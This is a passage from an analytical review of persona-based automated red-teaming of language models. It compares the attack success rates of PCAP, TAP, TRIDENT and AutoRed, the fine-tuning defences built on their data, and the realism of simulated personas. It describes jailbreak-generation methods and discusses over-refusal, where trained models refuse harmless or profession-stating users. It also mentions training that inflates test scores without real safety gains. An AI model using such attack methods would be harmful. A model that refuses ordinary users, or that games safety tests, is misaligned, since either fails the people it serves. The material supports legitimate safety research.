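With Llama 3.3 70B, the attack success rate (ASR) rose by 39.6 points, and the strategy cards alone produced 34.7 of them, or 88%. (The appendix lists the total rise as 37.0 points, which would make the cards' share 94%.) Personas mainly increased the number of successful prompts per goal, which roughly tripled from 0.72 to 2.14, while the cards barely changed it. IBM's Granite shows the same pattern, but its ASR started so close to 100% that it had little room to rise.

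The number of searches, rather than the personas, could explain the persona result, because the version with personas ran six searches and the version without them ran one. A search stops after it succeeds, so a single search rarely collects more than a prompt or two per goal, while running six gives more chances to collect prompts. *Persona-Conditioned Adversarial Prompting (PCAP)*, a companion paper (Morasso, Halimi and colleagues, 2026), reports the same comparison, and neither paper includes six searches without personas.

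Six plain searches might have raised the ASR as well. If one TAP search succeeds on 57.7% of goals and the searches are independent, the share of goals on which at least one of six succeeds is

1 − (1 − 0.577)⁶ = 99.4%.

PCAP reached 97.3%. The calculation overestimates TAP's success rate, because all six searches would tend to fail on the same hard goals. But it shows that running TAP six times could produce much of the gain without any persona.

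### Successful prompts per query

PCAP sent more queries to the target than TAP with every generator. Dividing successful prompts by queries shows whether the extra queries paid off. The table gives successful prompts per 100 queries, with PCAP in two versions that differ in one detail of the generator's instructions:

| Generator | TAP | PCAP, original wording | PCAP, revised wording |
|---|---|---|---|
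| Llama 3.3 70B | 1.28 | 1.85 | 3.30 |
| Granite 3.3 8B | 2.83 | 0.47 | 1.17 |
| Granite 4.0 H Tiny | 0.62 | 0.70 | 1.78 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 4.16 | 1.96 | 4.75 |
| Mixtral 8x22B | 1.49 | 1.34 | 2.51 |

With the revised wording, which the main results use, efficiency more than doubled for Llama 3.3 70B but fell by more than half for Granite 3.3 8B, which needed about 85 queries per successful prompt instead of 35. Morasso and colleagues' claim that the gains more than offset the extra queries is therefore not true of Granite 3.3 8B if the aim is to collect successful prompts. They do recommend a pilot run with each generator before choosing the number of personas.

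Morasso and colleagues removed a phrase from the generator's instructions after noticing that some models were exploiting it. This revision alone raised PCAP's ASR with Granite 3.3 8B from 81.2% to 98.7%, a larger change than the 10-point difference between PCAP and TAP.

The phrase came from TAP's instructions, and the paper doesn't make clear whether the TAP runs still included it. If they did, the fair comparison is between the first two columns of the table. In that comparison, PCAP is more efficient with only two of the five generators, and its ASR with Granite 3.3 8B is lower than TAP's.

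One of their other tests comes close to matching the number of queries. Morasso and colleagues added a filter to PCAP that drops any candidate too similar to another:

| Generator | TAP: queries per goal | TAP: ASR | PCAP with filter: queries per goal | PCAP with filter: ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 56 | 57.7% | 62 | 94.6% |
| Granite 4.0 H Tiny | 69 | 41.0% | 70 | 96.1% |
| Granite 3.3 8B | 37 | 88.7% | 96 | 87.3% |

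For the first two generators, PCAP's advantage can't come from more queries. It could still come from the strategy cards, the revised wording or the six separate starting points. Granite 3.3 8B used more than twice as many queries and had a slightly lower success rate. The filter removed 44% of Granite's candidates in each round, compared with 35% of Llama's, so a larger share of the smaller model's queries went to near-repeats.

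### Other parts of the generator's brief

A persona is only one part of the brief that the generator receives. Across the 22,500 attacks in their framing study, Feffer and colleagues found that the length of a brief, along with examples and definitions of harm, predicted the attack success rate (ASR).

The study did not isolate role-play, so it doesn't show how much a persona adds. A profile of more than a hundred words also lengthens the brief, and a list of the persona's manipulative skills may act much like examples of harm. In PCAP, the strategy cards also contain examples, which may account for part of the cards' effect on ASR.

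### A fairer comparison

A fair test would add the same amount of text to every brief and change only what the text describes. In the bookshop test, the versions could be:

| Version | Text added to the generator's brief | What a difference from the row above would show |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing | (starting point) |
| 2 | 40 words on the history of the shop's building | The effect of length |
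| 3 | 40 words on a book club that meets tonight | The effect of a relevant situation |
| 4 | 40 words on a retired teacher who runs a book club | The effect of describing a person |
| 5 | 40 words on the same teacher, who has not finished the book and must lead the discussion | The effect of a motive |

Versions 2 to 5 should each use the same number of different texts. If version 4 uses 1,000 texts about teachers, translators, beekeepers and so on, version 2 should use 1,000 texts about buildings. Otherwise, any benefit of varied prompts would be wrongly attributed to the personas, as may have happened in AutoRed's experiment.

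Each version would then get the same number of queries to the target and the same number of parallel searches. No search should stop at its first success, because that limits how many successful prompts it can find. If a model writes and scores new personas during the search, as in PersonaTeaming, those calls should also count towards the budget.

The target should also receive each finished question twice, once with a sentence saying who is asking and once without it. This separates the effect of the sender's claimed identity from the effect of a better question.

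The team should hide from the judge which version each reply came from, and people should check a sample of replies from each version. Besides the ASR, the team should report how many different requests succeeded, because a version could otherwise get a high ASR by repeating one successful request.

Such a test needs about 2,400 independent instructions for each version to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 15% to 18% at the usual 5% significance level. If the instructions come in groups of ten related rewrites, the test could need up to ten times as many.

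Newer models have since replaced most of the targets in these experiments, and in PersonaTeaming the effect of a single persona varied widely between models. A new test should therefore use current targets, but also include an older one, such as GPT-4o, for comparison with the earlier results. Tests on the newest models may need even larger samples because these models fail so rarely. Franco's rewritten requests succeeded 0.42% of the time on Anthropic's Fable 5. At that rate, showing that personas had doubled the success rate would take about 5,600 independent instructions for each version.

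## Fine-tuning tests of whether variety matters

Developers can test whether variety matters by fine-tuning one model on varied red-teaming instructions and another on the same number of repetitive ones, with safe replies in both datasets. They then send both models harmful requests that were not in either training set. If variety is useful, the model trained on varied instructions should refuse more of these requests.

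In the bookshop test, a chatbot trained on 1,000 versions of "Who took the necklace?" might refuse to name the thief but still reveal who wrote the anonymous letter. Training it on questions about culprits, motives and final twists makes it more likely to learn to keep the whole ending secret.

TRIDENT, AutoRed and PCAP all trained models on the instructions they generated, but only TRIDENT compared the results with training on other datasets.

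### TRIDENT against six other datasets

Wu and colleagues started with the base version of Llama 3.1 8B, which has had no safety training. They trained a separate copy on each dataset, using 3,000 examples from each because AART contains only that many. They used LoRA, which trains a small number of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged.

Four of the comparison datasets had no replies, so the team generated them with TRIDENT's method. HH_RLHF and SAFE_RLHF already had replies, so weak results for these two may reflect the replies rather than the instructions.

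The table gives the attack success rate after training, with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. BaseBench combines instructions from AART, AttaQ, HH_RLHF and SAFE_RLHF, and EdgeBench comes from TRIDENT-EDGE.

| Training data | HarmBench | BaseBench | StrongREJECT | SC-Safety | XSTest, past tense | AdvBench, persona modulation | EdgeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19% | 18% | 25% | 35% | 41% | 44% | 85% |
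| AART | 2% | 2% | 10% | 13% | 11% | 15% | 34% |
| AttaQ | 1% | 3% | 7% | 16% | 16% | 19% | 29% |
| HH_RLHF | 7% | 14% | 23% | 28% | 35% | 46% | 69% |
| SAFE_RLHF | 4% | 9% | 19% | 22% | 6% | 23% | 47% |
| WildBreak | 9% | 8% | 7% | 6% | 8% | 14% | 21% |
| WildChat | 7% | 12% | 20% | 11% | 11% | 29% | 26% |
| TRIDENT-EDGE | 2% | 2% | 9% | 8% | 3% | 9% | 18% |
| TRIDENT-CORE | 13% | 8% | 14% | 14% | – | – | – |

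(The TRIDENT-CORE row comes from a separate experiment, which appears to have used XSTest and AdvBench without the added tactics.)

TRIDENT-EDGE has the lowest average success rate, 7.3%, followed by WildBreak with 10.4%. TRIDENT-EDGE does not have the lowest rate on every benchmark, although Wu and colleagues state that it performs best across all seven. AttaQ had a lower rate on HarmBench, AttaQ and WildBreak on StrongREJECT, and WildBreak on SC-Safety. AART tied with TRIDENT-EDGE on HarmBench and BaseBench.

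TRIDENT-EDGE won outright only on the last three benchmarks, all of which use tactics from its own training data. On the other four, it averaged 5.3%, compared with 6.8% for both AART and AttaQ.

Many of these gaps are too small to rank the datasets reliably. If the team used all 313 StrongREJECT requests once, TRIDENT-EDGE trailed AttaQ by about six replies. Human evaluators also ranked the datasets differently, placing TRIDENT-EDGE first on HarmBench, StrongREJECT and SC-Safety, but behind WildBreak on XSTest and behind AART and AttaQ on BaseBench.

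Wu and colleagues found stronger evidence for TRIDENT-EDGE when they trained two other models on either TRIDENT-EDGE or WildBreak. On StrongREJECT, Gemma 7B's rate fell from 66% to 49% with WildBreak and to 18% with TRIDENT-EDGE. Mistral 7B's rate fell from 48% to 15% with WildBreak and to 8% with TRIDENT-EDGE. On the JailbreakV benchmark, Gemma's rates with the two datasets were nearly equal, at 26% and 24%.

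### The persona data without the tactics

TRIDENT-EDGE combines persona-based requests with jailbreak tactics, so its results can't show what the personas contributed. TRIDENT-CORE contains the same kind of requests without the tactics. The untrained model's rates on the first four benchmarks are identical in both experiments, so their results are probably comparable.

TRIDENT-CORE had the worst HarmBench result of any training set. Its average over the four benchmarks was 12.3%, behind AART, AttaQ and WildBreak. TRIDENT-EDGE's lead over the other datasets therefore comes from the tactics, or from keeping only rewritten instructions that had already succeeded against Llama 3.1 8B.

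The results for AttaQ and AART count against the claim that variety makes training data better. TRIDENT-CORE has the most even spread of intents and some of the least repetitive wording. AttaQ has the least even spread under the 100-category list and AART has the most repetitive wording, yet both produced safer models than TRIDENT-CORE did. BaseBench favours AttaQ and AART because it includes their instructions, but they remain well ahead when those are removed, at about 8% against 14%.

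The datasets differ in ways other than variety. For example, AART and AttaQ may resemble the benchmarks more closely. A fairer test changes one kind of variety within a single dataset, as Wu and colleagues tried to do in three ablations.

### Removing one kind of variety at a time

The team made two versions of TRIDENT-CORE to reduce its lexical variety. For one, a model rewrote the instructions in simpler words. For the other, the team selected instructions that shared many phrases. Both versions and the original sample had 3,000 examples each.

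| Training data | Average success rate over seven benchmarks |
|---|---|
| None | 26.9% |
| Instructions with shared phrases | 19.1% |
| Instructions in simpler words | 19.0% |
| Original TRIDENT-CORE | 12.3% |

The original also did better on each of the seven benchmarks, which is the best evidence in the paper that varied wording helps. But both alternatives change more than the wording. Instructions that share phrases often share an intent, so selecting them probably narrows the range of requests too. Simplifying an instruction can remove details that came from the persona, such as an occupation or a motive. Wu and colleagues told the model to preserve the malicious intent but report no check that it did.

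The second ablation compared a model trained only on violent and non-violent crimes with one trained on all 14 hazard domains. Both were safer than the untrained model. The model trained on two domains did somewhat better on requests from those domains and worse on requests from the others.

This suggests that training should cover the harms a developer cares about. But Wu and colleagues tried to keep lexical variety constant by using only instructions of 20 to 50 tokens, which controls length but not vocabulary. Requests about two kinds of crime probably use a narrower vocabulary than requests about 14 kinds of harm. All the test instructions also came from TRIDENT-CORE.

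Both experiments are relevant to persona generation because personas are supposed to make requests more varied in wording and intent. Neither experiment includes a set written without personas. A generator asked directly for requests in all 14 domains might provide the same coverage.

The third ablation applied different tactics to the same underlying requests. One set put every request in the past tense, another used only a rewriting method called ReNeLLM, and the last used TRIDENT-EDGE's mixture of tactics. The average success rates over seven benchmarks were 24%, 20% and 10%, respectively.

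The mixture's largest advantage was on AdvBench with persona modulation, where it reached 9%, compared with 36% for the ReNeLLM set and 49% for the past-tense set. Persona modulation is one of the six tactics in the mixture, so the model trained on the mixture had already seen it. TRIDENT-EDGE was also selected for success, and the paper mentions no such selection for the single-tactic sets. All three sets started from the same persona-based requests, so the experiment does not test the value of personas.

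### Variety in other training experiments

*Preventing Catastrophic Forgetting* (2025) compared fine-tuning on safety examples chosen at random with fine-tuning on examples spread across categories of harm. With 150 examples, the harmfulness score was 1.32 for the spread selection and 1.48 for the random one, against 2.37 with no safety data. With 1,000 examples, the scores were 0.53 and 0.57, respectively. Spreading examples across categories therefore helped more when there were fewer of them, perhaps because a larger random sample includes most categories anyway. It might help little with a set of 3,000, the size used in TRIDENT's experiments.

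Even a varied dataset may not prepare a model for kinds of failure it leaves out. Feng, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs*, trained their own guard models on data that excluded seven kinds of failure, such as extreme flattery and deception about tool use, and then tested them on those kinds. The models often missed these failures. Adding detectors that flag conversations unlike the training data raised the share caught from 39% to 45%. A model trained to refuse requests may have the same difficulty, although refusing requests is a different task from labelling conversations.

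### AutoRed's 2,000 examples

Diao and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B Instruct, which already had safety training, on 2,000 instructions from AutoRed-Medium, paired with refusals written by GPT-4o. They added 7,000 general instructions to keep the model from becoming too cautious.

| Test set | Success rate before | Success rate after |
|---|---|---|
| AutoRed-Hard | 70.4% | 0.4% |
| ReNeLLM | 44.6% | 19.4% |
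| BeaverTails | 1.6% | 0.1% |
| CodeChameleon | 2.6% | 3.7% |

The 25-point drop on ReNeLLM is the most useful result, because training on AutoRed's one-line questions evidently helped the model resist a different style of attack. ReNeLLM hides requests in tasks such as completing code or a table. The model did not improve on CodeChameleon, which encrypts requests; nine more of the 820 prompts succeeded, which could be chance. The model had little room to improve on BeaverTails.

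Without a comparison set, these results show that AutoRed can improve a model's safety but not that its variety or personas were responsible. To test this, Diao and colleagues would need to train a second copy of the model on 2,000 instructions written without personas, with the same general examples and refusals written in the same way.

### PCAP's adapters and a second attack

Morasso and colleagues trained adapters, small modules added to a model whose original weights stay fixed. The training set paired 300 successful PCAP prompts, six for each of 50 harmful goals, with refusals that each named the prompt's goal and attack strategies.

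They tested the fine-tuned model on 400 harmful prompts from HarmBench and 400 harmless ones from Dolly, a collection of everyday instructions. The F1 score falls when a model accepts harmful prompts or refuses harmless ones.

| Model | F1 before | F1 after | Harmful prompts refused | Harmless prompts refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Granite 3.3 8B | 0.53 | 0.96 | 146 → 397 | 8 → 26 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.42 | 0.93 | 107 → 346 | 1 → 2 |
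| Qwen 3.5 9B | 0.41 | 0.98 | 104 → 399 | 6 → 17 |

These are the best results reported for each model. With longer training, Granite refused 34 of the 400 harmless prompts and Qwen refused 23. Morasso and colleagues attribute such errors to training only on harmful examples and recommend adding harmless ones.

They then reran PCAP against the trained models. For Qwen, the share of goals on which an attack succeeded fell from 49–91% to 8–31%, depending on the generator. For Granite, it fell from 100% to 34–76%. For Llama, it stayed at 97–100%, although the attacks needed about three to four times as many queries.

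Llama's two results are compatible because HarmBench measures single prompts, while PCAP keeps trying.

This experiment also lacks a comparison set. Training another adapter on 300 successful prompts from TAP, the search method without personas, would show whether a model learns more from PCAP's prompts than from TAP's.

### Testing on data from the same generator

AutoRed's largest gain, from 70.4% to 0.4%, is the hardest to interpret. The training and test instructions came from the same generator, prompt and persona collection, and every instruction starts with a description of the persona. A model could do well by learning to recognise this format instead of the harm.

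Suppose the bookshop trains two chatbots. One learns to refuse spoilers, and the other learns to refuse anyone who introduces themselves:

| Question | Correct response | Chatbot that refuses spoilers | Chatbot that refuses introductions |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I am a beekeeper who reviews novels. Who took the necklace?" | Refuse | Refuses | Refuses |
| "Who took the necklace?" | Refuse | Refuses | Answers |
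| "I am a beekeeper who reviews novels. Do you sell bookmarks?" | Answer | Answers | Refuses |

AutoRed-Hard contains only supposedly harmful questions with an introduction, so both chatbots would get a perfect score on an equivalent test. The gain on ReNeLLM suggests that AutoRed's model did not rely only on the introduction, but it doesn't show how much the introduction contributed. Diao and colleagues could estimate this by removing the persona sentences from AutoRed-Hard and retesting the model.

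EdgeBench has a similar weakness, since it comes from the dataset used to train the TRIDENT-EDGE model. PCAP's test on HarmBench is better in this respect because different people wrote its prompts for a different purpose.

Anthropic found the same problem in its more capable Claude models. Training on ethical dilemmas similar to those in a test of misbehaviour lowered the measured rate of misbehaviour but did not improve the results of separate automated audits. Training on documents about Claude's constitution and stories about AIs behaving admirably improved alignment, even though this material looked nothing like the test. Training data that resembles a test can therefore improve a model's score without making the model much safer in general.

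### Refusing the profession instead of the request

AutoRed's personas are mostly ordinary professionals. If a model is trained on hundreds of questions from engineers and pharmacists and every reply is a refusal, it may learn to treat a stated profession as a warning sign. A chatbot that refuses users because they mention their job would be useless to many honest customers.

None of the three teams tested for a bias against people who state their job. Diao and colleagues found that scores on MT-Bench, a test of general ability, barely changed (7.2 before training and 7.0 after), but general questions would not reveal such a bias. They mention "persona-based defense training" as a concern for future tests, in which they plan to include the persona description only some of the time. PCAP's harmless prompts were ordinary instructions rather than everyday questions from its personas.

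XSTest is designed to detect exaggerated safety behaviour, so it could have helped Wu and colleagues check for new refusals, but they used it to measure attack success. They also found that training made the model more helpful, partly because the untrained base model often gave irrelevant answers or repeated the question. That improvement could hide new refusals.

Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, explain that such refusals can arise when a model learns to associate refusing with the harmless words and situations that harmful training requests also contain. To test this, they removed the harmful part of each training request and kept the rest. A request about stealing documents from a filing cabinet, for example, became one about retrieving them legally.

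Before safety training, an uncensored Llama 3 model refused 3.6% of the harmless versions. After training on harmful requests alone, it refused all of them. With general harmless examples mixed in, it still refused 71%. The 7,000 general instructions in AutoRed's training set may therefore do little to stop a model from refusing an engineer's ordinary question.

Harmless examples that closely matched the harmful ones were much better at reducing refusals of harmless prompts than general examples were. Xue and colleagues compared 248 matched examples with about 22,000 general ones. The model trained with the general examples refused 96% of a set of school mathematics problems, while the one trained with the matched examples refused 1%. On OR-Bench-Hard, a collection of harmless prompts that models often refuse, the first model refused almost 100% and the second 59%. However, with the matched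 examples, attacks on one harmful benchmark succeeded 8% of the time instead of 1%.

They did not test stated professions, but the same remedy should apply. For every suspicious question from a satellite engineer, a developer could add a routine question from the same engineer, with a helpful answer. *Safety for Whom?* (2026) uses a similar approach. Its pipeline generates harmful requests with personas, then turns each into a harmful paraphrase and a harmless question on a nearby topic. Training on these pairs mainly reduced false refusals on held-out pairs.

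Role-play prompts need the same treatment. *Self-Mined Hardness for Safety Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports that an 8-billion-parameter model refused harmless prompts that looked like jailbreaks in 17.5% of attempts. It refused about 9% of the prompts all four times they were tried. If every prompt had been equally likely to cause a refusal, it would have refused only about 0.1% all four times, so the model must have consistently refused certain prompts. The proposed solution is to train the model on such prompts paired with its own helpful answers.

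*Refuse without Refusal* (2026) found that opening training replies with a statement of refusal contributes to false refusals. Training only on the explanation that follows reduced them and rarely made models less safe. TRIDENT's replies, which explain the harm and offer an alternative, may therefore cause fewer false refusals than a standard apology, but nobody has compared the two on persona-based requests.

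There is some direct evidence that words describing a person can trigger refusals. In *No for Some, Yes for Others*, Plaza-del-Arco, Röttger and colleagues (2025) gave 16 models personas based on gender, race, religion or disability and asked them to classify texts. When rating offensiveness, Qwen1.5 32B never refused without a persona but refused 17% of the time with one. Qwen2.5 32B never refused in either case. These personas were roles for the target model, not descriptions of the user, so the results show only that the risk is plausible and varies between models.

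### Larger models

The models trained in the three persona papers have 7 to 9 billion parameters, and no other team appears to have repeated the experiments on a larger model. The gains might be smaller on models with more safety training. Even the chat version of Llama 3.1 8B gave a fully harmful reply to only 1% of TRIDENT-CORE's instructions, so further training on that dataset has little to correct.

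Leading models may also have safeguards that fine-tuning doesn't change. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026) found that a separate classifier blocked Claude Opus 5 from answering 17.4% of OR-Bench-Hard, while the model refused another 6.2%. About three-quarters of the false refusals came from the classifier, and training only the model on matched persona examples would not change those refusals. A classifier trained on harmful persona-based requests could also learn the same bias against professions.

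## Whether simulated personas stand in for people

A persona can make a dataset more varied even if no real person resembles it. Some of the interest in personas also comes from a larger hope that a model writing as a nurse or a pensioner will find the harms a real one would find. One motive Deng and colleagues give for PersonaTeaming is that red-teamers' identities and backgrounds shape their strategies, and therefore the risks they uncover.

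### What people notice and what it costs them

For *Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping*, Kim, Lim and colleagues (2026) recruited 20 students and graduates of South Korean universities outside Seoul, who are commonly stereotyped as less able. Each spent up to 45 minutes trying to make a chatbot express that stereotype. Together they made 82 attempts and counted 52 as successes.

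Many red-teamers drew on their own experiences. A private tutor had heard that parents in one competitive district wanted tutors only from prestigious universities, and built a scenario around such a parent. Others used their unease as a guide and pressed further when a reply felt familiar.

The harms they recorded were often subtle. The most common, which they marked 35 times, was a reply that assumed graduates of regional universities were inferior. A guard classifier might label many such replies safe, so an automated pipeline could produce them without recording a failure.

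The study had no outsiders for comparison, so it can't show that insiders elicit more harm. Kim and colleagues cite earlier work in which members of a stereotyped group rated the same conversations as more harmful than outsiders did, but that is evidence about judging harm rather than eliciting it.

Each participant received $38, or about $9 per attempt across the group, not counting the researchers' time. Participants' distress also rose sharply during the task, by an average slightly larger than the standard deviation of the individual changes. Five of the 20 reacted badly enough that the researchers recommended follow-up support, even though the team had excluded seven applicants with signs of trauma. Still, 14 participants wanted more time, and several described pride or a sense of purpose.

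*When Testing AI Tests Us* (2025) likens the strain of red-teaming to that of content moderation and adds that red-teamers have to act out harmful roles. Simulation could take over the acting, but people would still have to read some of the replies to check them.

In practice, red-teamers often work without input from real users. *Organization Matters* (2025) describes interviews with 15 red-teamers, who rarely drew on users' perspectives. Some tried to act as proxies for users themselves. In such a team, a simulated persona would replace an employee's guess about users rather than a real user's input.

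### The PersonaTeaming Playground study

Deng and colleagues also built PersonaTeaming Playground, an interface in which people write their own personas. The system rewrites seed prompts to suit each persona, and the user can edit the results or ask for suggestions. Eleven practitioners who evaluate and red-team generative AI tried it in three sessions, thinking aloud as they worked:

| Session | Length | Help available |
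|---|---|---|
| 1 | About 10 minutes | None; participants rewrote seed prompts by hand |
| 2 | About 10 minutes | Risk categories and attack styles from Rainbow Teaming |
| 3 | About 30 minutes | Personas they wrote themselves, with automatic rewrites and suggestions |

Ten of the 11 participants wrote about themselves, and all ten mentioned hobbies such as cooking or hiking. When writing in the third person, participants tended to describe expertise and skills, such as those of a spy who speaks three languages. Their personas resembled the ordinary users and expert attackers in the automated experiments.

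Participants were more reluctant to escalate harmful content when writing in the first person. One explained, "Writing 'I' felt too close and I kept pulling back." Deng and colleagues suggest that third-person personas could protect red-teamers' wellbeing, though this may make the prompts less like those of real users. But participants chose which form to use, and their third-person characters were often experts with skills such as manipulation, so the type of character may have mattered as much as the pronoun.

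The automatic rewrites surprised all the participants, including those who had described themselves. One participant said some rewrites were not things they would do or say, but were plausible and useful for an attack. Several used the suggestions to break out of a repetitive pattern, often keeping the general idea and moving it to a different situation.

Such comments support using personas as a source of ideas but count against using them as stand-ins for people. The model wrote requests that a person would not have made, even when it worked from that person's own self-description. This should be an easy case, because people know themselves well. Another participant said that most rewrites sounded like outsiders describing a group, not like its members.

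Participants who edited the rewrites more had more successful attacks (a correlation of 0.79), while those who wrote more personas had fewer (−0.68). Deng and colleagues suggest that refining prompts is more productive than adding personas. However, each edit is another chance to succeed, and time spent writing personas leaves less time for editing.

The study can't show that personas improved anyone's red-teaming. The persona session always came last, after 20 minutes of practice, and lasted three times as long as either of the others. Deng and colleagues acknowledge that the order was a problem and that they recruited participants through their own networks. They also don't say who decided whether an attack had succeeded, and they report no independent scoring of the prompts. A stronger study would vary the order, give each method equal time, and have outside raters score the results without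 knowing which method produced them.

### How closely simulated people match real ones

Most research on persona fidelity uses surveys and everyday tasks. *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* (2026) compares persona-prompted answers with a human survey and reports an average gap of 29 percentage points across demographic groups. In 110 comparisons where one human group favoured a position more than another, the persona answers differed in the same direction in 49, differed in the opposite direction in 51, and tied in ten, which is about what chance would produce.

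A persona may also have almost no effect. In *Readable, Faithful, Used* (2026), replacing a persona's entire demographic identity moved the model's answers by less than 2% of their error, and not reliably in the right direction. An answer 20 points from the truth, for example, would move by less than 0.4 points. Attributes based on race had the weakest effect.

In other cases the persona affects the output in the wrong way. *Veracity labels flip the emotional tone of language models* (2026) cites evidence that models sometimes replace the position a persona is supposed to hold with one that fits a demographic stereotype. *Necessary for What?* (2026) calls group differences "label-following" when they depend more on the demographic label in the prompt than on the individual. In the bookshop test, a generator might have every pensioner ask about large print, regardless of the rest of their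 description.

Security and privacy are closer to red-teaming. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *How Well Can LLM Agents Simulate End-User Security and Privacy Attitudes*, turned 15 studies of people into 30 tests and ran them on 12 models with four kinds of persona. The models' average scores ranged from 50 to 64 out of 100. Larger models were not reliably better. GPT-4.1 scored 50, while the smaller GPT-4.1 Mini scored 61.

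These scores are not percentages of correct answers. For tests of behaviour, Li and colleagues divide the share of simulated people who act in one condition by the share who act in another. If this ratio r is between 1 and 100, the score is

score = 50 + 50 × ln(r) / ln(100).

A change that has no effect gives r = 1 and a score of 50. The median behaviour score was 51.5, or a ratio of about 1.15, so in half the cases the simulated people reacted only slightly, not at all, or in the wrong direction. But even a simulation that perfectly reproduced a human ratio of 1.4 would score only 54, because small effects score low on this scale.

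Adding relevant detail to a persona sometimes made the simulated people too uniform. One question asked whether people shred or burn personal documents before throwing them away. With personas that described a general attitude to privacy, 461 of 759 gave the highest answer, and 125 mentioned practical obstacles such as not owning a shredder. With personas written for that topic, 754 gave the highest answer and one mentioned lacking the equipment. The topic-specific personas did slightly better on tests of behaviour, however. TRIDENT and PersonaTeaming also write personas to suit a particular harm or seed prompt, so they may produce similarly uniform people.

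Simulated people also behave differently from real people in conversation. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compares 31 simulators with 451 people on the same 165 tasks. The simulators were more uniform and cooperative, gave more information at the start, and pushed back less when something went wrong. A simulated red-teamer with the same habits could miss failures that appear only after persistent questioning. Kim and colleagues' participants averaged 6.7 turns per attack, and one attack took 26.

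Some results are more encouraging. *Assessing Risks of Large Language Models in Mental Health Support* (2026) reports strong agreement between simulated patients and standard psychological instruments on all 26 persona characteristics, and that clinicians rated the patients' realism above neutral. For *SAFE-Teen* (2026), four clinicians compared ten conversations to judge which of two simulated teenagers was more realistic.

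Such ratings show that a conversation is believable, which Li and colleagues distinguish from being accurate enough to predict what people will do. The ratings also don't show whether the personas vary, since ten simulated teenagers could each be believable and all be the same kind of teenager.

### Harms found by people and by simulations

No published study appears to have compared the harms found by human red-teamers with those found by personas based on them when both had the same target, brief and number of attempts.

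Lee and colleagues found that their simulated harmful comments were about as varied in language and topic as those in human-curated datasets, and harder for moderation systems to detect. But the simulated comments could be equally varied and still contain different harms from the human-curated ones.

*Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) compared the failures that simulated users revealed in an AI agent with those that people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria ran into, although on ordinary retail tasks. The failures differed, and tests with simulated users underestimated the agent's performance on hard tasks and overestimated it on moderately difficult ones. Simulated users were least like real users when those users spoke African American Vernacular English or Indian English.

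*The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming* (2025) compares people with automated attacks that did not use personas. The automated attacks had a higher success rate on most challenges, but people sometimes did better when a challenge required creative reasoning. *Bridging the Scale Gap* (2026) combines the two approaches. It starts with prompts that people wrote, because automated methods tend to miss culturally specific harms in image generators, and then expands those prompts automatically.

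A direct comparison would also need to give people and models the same brief. Feffer and colleagues found that people are often told what not to do, while models are often told that no ethical constraints apply. If simulated red-teamers found more extreme harms, the difference in briefs could be the reason.

Kim and colleagues' study could provide the human data for such a comparison. A team could write a persona for each of the 20 participants, give the generator the same brief, and allow it the same number of attempts and turns against the same models. Other graduates of regional universities could then rate all the replies without knowing whether a participant or the generator had elicited them. The ratings would show which harms only the participants had found.

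### Personas for search and personas for representation

A persona used to search for failures only has to lead the generator to requests it would not otherwise write. If a lighthouse keeper's question makes the bookshop's chatbot name the thief, the failure is real even if no lighthouse keeper has ever visited the shop. At worst, an unrealistic persona wastes some queries. But real customers may still find failures when the search finds none.

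A persona used for representation has to behave like the people it describes, because the tester wants to know how often a failure happens or whom it affects. Suppose 90% of the shop's customers are adults and 10% are children, and the chatbot reveals endings to 5% of the adults and 30% of the children who ask. The overall rate is

0.9 × 5% + 0.1 × 30% = 7.5%.

If the simulated children write like polite adults and get an ending only 10% of the time, the estimate falls to 5.5%, even if the proportion of children is correct. The simulation also understates the children's own rate by a factor of three.

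Different claims therefore need different evidence:

| Claim | Evidence needed |
|---|---|
| The model can fail in this way | A reply that people confirm is harmful |
| Personas help to find failures | More distinct, confirmed failures than the same number of queries finds without personas |
| A certain share of users will receive harmful replies | The makeup of the user population, and a check of simulated requests against real ones in each group |
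| The model treats two groups differently | Equivalent requests, in language that members of each group recognise as their own |

*A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior* (2026) states that its simulated users are meant to stress-test chatbots, not to reproduce the full variety of real patients, and it draws no conclusions about differences between the sexes. One dataset maker interviewed for *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* applied a looser standard, considering a dataset representative because it had samples from every risk category. That standard addresses which harms the dataset covers, but not who would make the requests.

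Paglieri and colleagues compared their personas' answers to a personality questionnaire with those of real people. About 98% of the personas fell within the human range, which is realistic enough for search, but together they covered only 63% of the human distribution. An existing collection, Nemotron Personas, covered 51.5%. Even personas that match people's personalities may not write the same requests as those people.

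Any test of representation also has to allow for the fact that people differ from one another. *Synthia* (2025) does this with a "fidelity gap", calculated for each group:

fidelity gap = distance between human and simulated answers − natural variation among the human answers

If the distance is 0.30 and the natural variation is 0.10, subtracting the variation leaves a gap of 0.20. For red-teaming, the same calculation could use requests instead of survey answers, but it would need real requests from each group. Logs of real misuse could supply some, although each kind of log captures only certain harms and users.

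Deng and colleagues want to use personas to check whether a model's refusals and helpfulness hold up across groups, not to rank groups by how well they attack. They recommend reporting the personas that failed to elicit harm as well as those that succeeded. This use depends on how accurately the personas represent each group, because if the generator writes a caricature of Indian English, the target model may be reacting to the caricature. For high-stakes subjects, Deng and colleagues recommend that someone from the relevant community review the persona or, ideally, help write it.
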